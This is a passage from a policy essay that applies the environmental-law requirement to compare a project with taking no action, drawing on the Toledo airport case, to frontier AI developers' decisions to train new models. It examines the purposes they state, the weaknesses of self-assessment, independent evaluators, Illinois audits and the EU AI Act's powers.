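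OpenAI gave a version of the first reason in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effect on society, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. If the company's purpose is to stay at the frontier, the assessor can compare frontier models with each other but has to reject the option of training none. To serve that purpose, the company also needs a new model each time a rival releases a better one.

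An assessor who followed Cudahy would ask why the company wants its position. The Charter's broader goal is for very capable AI to benefit everyone. OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. It also promised that if a careful project came close to building such AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it instead. An assessor could therefore find one purpose in the Charter that rules out holding back and another that sometimes requires it.

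Amodei's argument that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first can also support a broader purpose. If the aim is to keep democratic countries ahead, a model from another American company might achieve it. Buckley similarly argued that Congress wanted the country to have cargo hubs, and that it made little difference nationally whether Toledo got one. Anthropic could reply that it would build the model more safely than its competitors, but the assessor could ask for evidence of that difference between the companies' models.

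The second purpose resembles a reason that Anthropic gives in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company wrote that commercial success allows it to do research on frontier models and to influence policy and industry norms, but that it must be willing to give up that success when its mission requires it.

If the stated purpose is to fund safety research, the assessor can check whether the money could come from elsewhere. Suppose the new model would earn $2 billion more than it cost, and the company would spend 5% of that, or $100 million, on safety research. The company might be able to raise that amount from investors or from sales of its existing models. The assessor should also subtract the cost of any research that only the new model made necessary.

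Anthropic has argued since 2023 that some safety research requires frontier models, so money alone would not be enough. This is a better reason for training a model than the need for funds. But it does not justify selling the model, because researchers can study it unreleased.

The third purpose is the easiest to test. In 2025 Google introduced an "AI co-scientist", built on its existing Gemini 2.0 model, to help researchers generate hypotheses. A developer could give one group of scientists its existing model with better search and analysis software, give another group the model alone, and measure how much the software helped. If it helped enough, the developer could achieve its purpose without training a new model. Adding the software would be a separate alternative, like the local flood protection on the Chehalis, because under pure no action scientists would keep the assistant they have.

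A real developer would probably claim all three purposes, and perhaps only a new frontier model would serve them all. Marion similarly combined two water shortages into a single project. The assessor can separate the purposes and ask whether the company could pay for its research with existing products and improve its assistant with software. If so, the only remaining purpose would be to stay at the frontier, which the company would have to defend on its own merits.

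A stated purpose can also be too broad. If the purpose is to benefit humanity, the alternatives include vaccines and clean water, and no AI developer can usefully compare its model with all of them. Thomas warned that a project could "collapse under the weight of the possibilities" if an agency framed its goals too broadly. For a frontier model, a sensible middle course would be to name the service the public is supposed to receive but not the company that provides it.

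### Who writes the comparison

In the Toledo case, the port authority hired the consultants who wrote most of the impact statement. The regulations required the FAA to choose the consultants, but it had only agreed to the port authority's choice. The D.C. Circuit found that this broke the rules but let the statement stand, because the mistake had not compromised the objectivity of the process. The court was more concerned that one firm, Coffman Associates, had never declared whether it had an interest in the outcome. Coffman was also preparing a noise study for the port authority, and the size of that job depended on what happened to the airport. The court ordered the FAA to obtain the declaration.

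Since 2023, NEPA has allowed project applicants to prepare their own impact statements under the agency's procedures. As Martin and Perls explain, the agency must evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents. The Department of the Interior, which already accepted shorter assessments written by applicants, now accepts full impact statements from them too. The Council on Environmental Quality's template also allows a contractor hired by the applicant to write the document under the agency's supervision.

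Applicants know their projects best, and this arrangement can save time. But it works only if someone at the agency has the knowledge and time to disagree. Supervision is especially important for the purpose and the no-action alternative. An engineer can check a noise measurement, but a company's statement that it has no other options is much harder to disprove, as the FAA's acceptance of Burlington's letter showed.

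AI developers mostly assess themselves, and usually no agency has to take responsibility for the result. In the 2021 article *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst considered what would happen if the law required private companies to assess their own systems. He thought they would inevitably have a good deal of discretion, because only they have the necessary information and expertise. He expected that the profit motive and the wish to avoid liability would make it hard, at least at first, to get companies to consider social effects early in a project.

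Liability is a particular problem for a no-action chapter. If a company wrote that the public would be safer without its model and then released the model, a victim's lawyer would want to use that statement as evidence in court, so the company's own lawyers would probably prefer vaguer wording.

Selbst still favoured assessments because he thought even incomplete ones could leave a record of what companies had decided and why, which would help lawmakers write better rules later. That is a good reason to require the chapter, but a weaker reason to expect its author to recommend against the project.

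*Assembling Accountability*, a report by the research institute Data & Society, compares impact assessments in fields ranging from the environment to privacy and human rights. It warns against relying by default on self-assessment and narrow technical measurements, and observes that companies have strong economic incentives to keep the process internal. It recommends that a wide range of people, including those a system might harm, help decide how the assessment will work.

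The report also explains why a technical test can miss the most important harm. A facial recognition system can lead to a wrongful arrest if it misidentifies someone, but it can also discourage people from attending a protest even if it identifies everyone correctly. Similarly, a frontier model could pass every test of its safeguards and still cause harm through the uses its developer intended. An author who asked only whether the model worked as designed would have no reason to compare it with having no model.

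Neither work measures how often companies reach the wrong conclusion about their own systems. Their argument relies on incentives and on experience in other fields, and it is strongest where the author must make a judgement that nobody can easily check. One solution would be for the developer to supply test results and plans, while someone it did not choose writes the statement of purpose and the forecast of what would happen without the model.

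### What outsiders may question

An outside assessor may not be independent. Selbst doubted that professional assessors would solve the problem, because they would depend on the industry for money and might need a reputation as friendly to it. An assessor also needs permission to ask the right question, and current remedies differ in whether they give it.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators. These evaluators could see problems that a company would not put in a report, and their findings might persuade it to delay a model. But the tasks OpenAI has announced for its evaluators do not include judging whether it should train the model at all. If an evaluator told the company that the model was unnecessary, the company could treat the comment as outside the evaluator's job.

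Illinois law relies on audits, and the standard a developer has to meet determines what an auditor can question. If the standard is the developer's own safety framework, the auditor can report that the developer broke a promise to stop, but not that the promise was too weak or that nobody needed the model. If lawmakers wanted auditors to examine the decision to build a model, they would have to require the developer to justify that decision and let the auditor check the justification.

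The EU has the strongest powers of the three. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can therefore challenge the decision to release a model as well as the model's safeguards. These powers mainly concern models on the EU market, so they offer less control over a decision to train a model outside the EU. The Commission would also assess whether the provider had complied with the law and controlled the risks, and a provider can do both without showing that the public needs the model.

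The Commission cannot tell a company to write better research software instead of training a new model. Similarly, the FAA could not order Burlington to stay in Fort Wayne. But Buckley noted that the FAA could refuse to approve the Toledo plan, and he thought that was reason enough to study Fort Wayne. By the same reasoning, the Commission could ask what the public would lose before deciding whether to have a model withdrawn, although the AI Act does not require a developer to prepare that comparison in advance.
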